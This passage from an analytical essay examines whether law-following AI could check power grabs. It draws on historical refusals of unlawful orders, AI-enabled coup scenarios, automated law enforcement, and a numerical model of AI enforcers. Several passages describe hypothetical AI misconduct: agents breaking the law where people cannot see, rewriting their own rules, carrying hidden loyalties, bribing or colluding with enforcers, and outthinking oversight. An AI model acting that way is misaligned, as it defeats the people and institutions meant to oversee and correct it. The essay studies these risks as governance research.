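The disposition to follow the law would also have to survive from one generation of AI to the next. A law requiring every new agent to be law-following might help, because a law-following AI would obey it when designing its successors. But if each generation had a 99% chance of passing the disposition on intact, the chance of it surviving 50 generations would be only about 60%, unless somebody checked and corrected the new models.

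Kolt supports this line of research but doubts that current methods will be enough for superhuman agents. Telling today's agents to comply with the law can make them comply more often, but a superhuman agent might break the law only in ways that people can't see. In early 2026 he noted that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models did not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints", though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that governments could in principle require all models to start from certain rules.

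Even perfect compliance with the law might not be enough, because people wrote it for other people. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI every financial rule in the world and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. It might find loopholes that nobody had thought of, or that nobody could understand. Billions of agents might also make small decisions that are each lawful and harmless but together do great damage. Kolt acknowledges that law has faced similar problems with companies and governments, with mixed results.

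Bad laws are a more direct problem. Congress took the Black Hills by passing a statute, and Highland landlords evicted their tenants through the courts. An AI that always obeyed the authorities' reading of the law would have helped with both. A constitution that protects property is some defence, but only if its protections are hard to amend and the AI interprets them faithfully. Kolt also points out that AIs may help write the rules they obey. At Anthropic's invitation, several Claude models helped draft their own constitution. An AI with influence over financial regulation might make the rules more lenient for itself.

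### What human refusal has prevented

Illegal orders have always needed people to carry them out. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as head of government. His opponents in the city mostly had no soldiers, but senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and workers held a general strike. He gave up within five days.

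Refusal can also help people trying to seize power. Germany's army chiefs had declined to defend the elected government against Kapp because they did not want troops to fire on other troops. One person's refusal may also achieve little. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing, but the authorities imprisoned him and other commanders obeyed. Human discretion is an unreliable protection, but it forces a ruler to keep enough people willing to cooperate.

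In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need in three ways. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to him personally. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then used. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. People would lose both their ability to refuse and the protection that comes from leaks, because a plot that needs few human helpers has few people who might reveal it.

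Their argument is about what future systems could do, since nobody has carried out such a coup. Soldiers also look harder to replace than clerks, because useful general-purpose robots are still rare. But Kapp failed largely because of clerks, bankers and strikers, and a ruler with obedient software might manage without many such people years before he could manage without an army.

Law-following AI is partly an attempt to restore the check that human officials provide when they refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that ordinary AI agents in government would be much more willing than human staff to follow such orders. An agent strongly committed to the law might be more willing to refuse them than most officials are, since it would have no family to threaten and no pension to lose.

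An AI would still have to decide which orders were lawful, and people who seize power usually claim legal authority. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote exceeded the required two-thirds, but the government had arrested or excluded the Communist deputies, and armed Nazis stood in the chamber. A human official might have recognized that the process wasn't genuine, though most went on working. An AI would need to judge whether a procedure was genuine as well as whether someone had followed it.

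Kolt warns that agents built on a handful of models could share the same biases and mistakes. A hundred thousand human officials will disagree about a doubtful order, so some of them may resist it. If copies of one model replaced those officials, the copies might all refuse, which would be an excellent defence against a coup, or they might all obey.

### Machines that police people

Kolt expects AI agents to enforce the law as well as be subject to it. They could look for tax evasion, watch traffic cameras and issue fines. Later they might decide which laws to enforce and against whom. Governments have started by using AI to draft rules. A Brazilian city used it to write legislation in 2023, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. Giving AI the power to punish people would be a much bigger step.

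One danger is what Kolt calls "perfect enforcement", where AI catches every offence. Suppose a driver speeds 200 times a year, the fine is $100, and the police catch 1% of offences. She pays about $200 a year. Under perfect enforcement, the same law would cost her $20,000. Legislators could reduce the fines, but Kolt is more concerned about laws that people ought to be able to resist. Civil disobedience is much harder if the authorities detect and punish every act immediately. People who wanted to challenge an unjust law in court might face penalties before they got a hearing.

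AI could also change laws faster than people could learn them, or set standards of care that no human could meet. A person might then break the law constantly without knowing it, and whoever directed the enforcers could choose when to punish her. Kolt thinks that if people lost control of the enforcers, the AIs might use those powers themselves, in ways that are hard to predict.

Machine enforcement has one great advantage for people, which is that a police force of AIs could perhaps seize the accounts of an AI strong enough to resist any human police force. The promise of 80 might then hold even after people had lost all power, provided that the AI police wanted to enforce it.

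### Does law only move the problem to its enforcer?

Mohseni thinks this proviso brings back the original problem. The AI police would have to care about people, so binding institutions only "move the alignment question to the enforcer".

Mohseni is right that a law can't enforce itself, but he leaves out enforcers who act for their own reasons. An AI might punish the theft of human property because it relies on the same property law, as Assadi hopes, and it could do so without caring about people. Mohseni could more safely claim that someone must have a reason to enforce the law, and that alignment is one possible reason.

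Moving the question may also make it easier to answer. In the example, breaking the promise gains the AI 60 and costs people 60. If the AI weighs people's losses by α and its own gains by 1 − α, as in Mohseni's model, it keeps the promise only if α is at least 0.5. An enforcer with no stake in the 60 gives up much less. If enforcing the promise costs it 3, an α of about 0.05 is enough. (As before, these values depend on the units.)

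The AI might bribe the enforcer, though. It could pay up to 60, and the enforcer would also save the 3, so the enforcer would need an α just above 0.5 to stay honest. Having a separate enforcer would then no longer be an advantage.

Dividing the job among several enforcers would restore some of it. Suppose any one of five enforcers could uphold the promise alone, again at a cost of 3. The AI would have to buy off all five, so it could offer each at most 12 if it paid them equally. An α of 0.2 would then be enough for each to refuse. But five copies of one model might all accept the same offer, and five enforcers that wanted the property themselves could agree to split it.

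A separate enforcer also has a narrower job than the AI it polices, which could make it easier to test. People could give it no other goals, limit what it owned and build it differently from the AIs it watched. But it must still be capable enough to catch them. Mohseni warns that a rising AI may be able to outthink whatever enforces its promises. A simple enforcer that people can understand is probably easier to fool. A more capable enforcer could help to check other AIs, but people would be less able to check it. Once they had lost their other leverage, they could not replace a badly chosen one.
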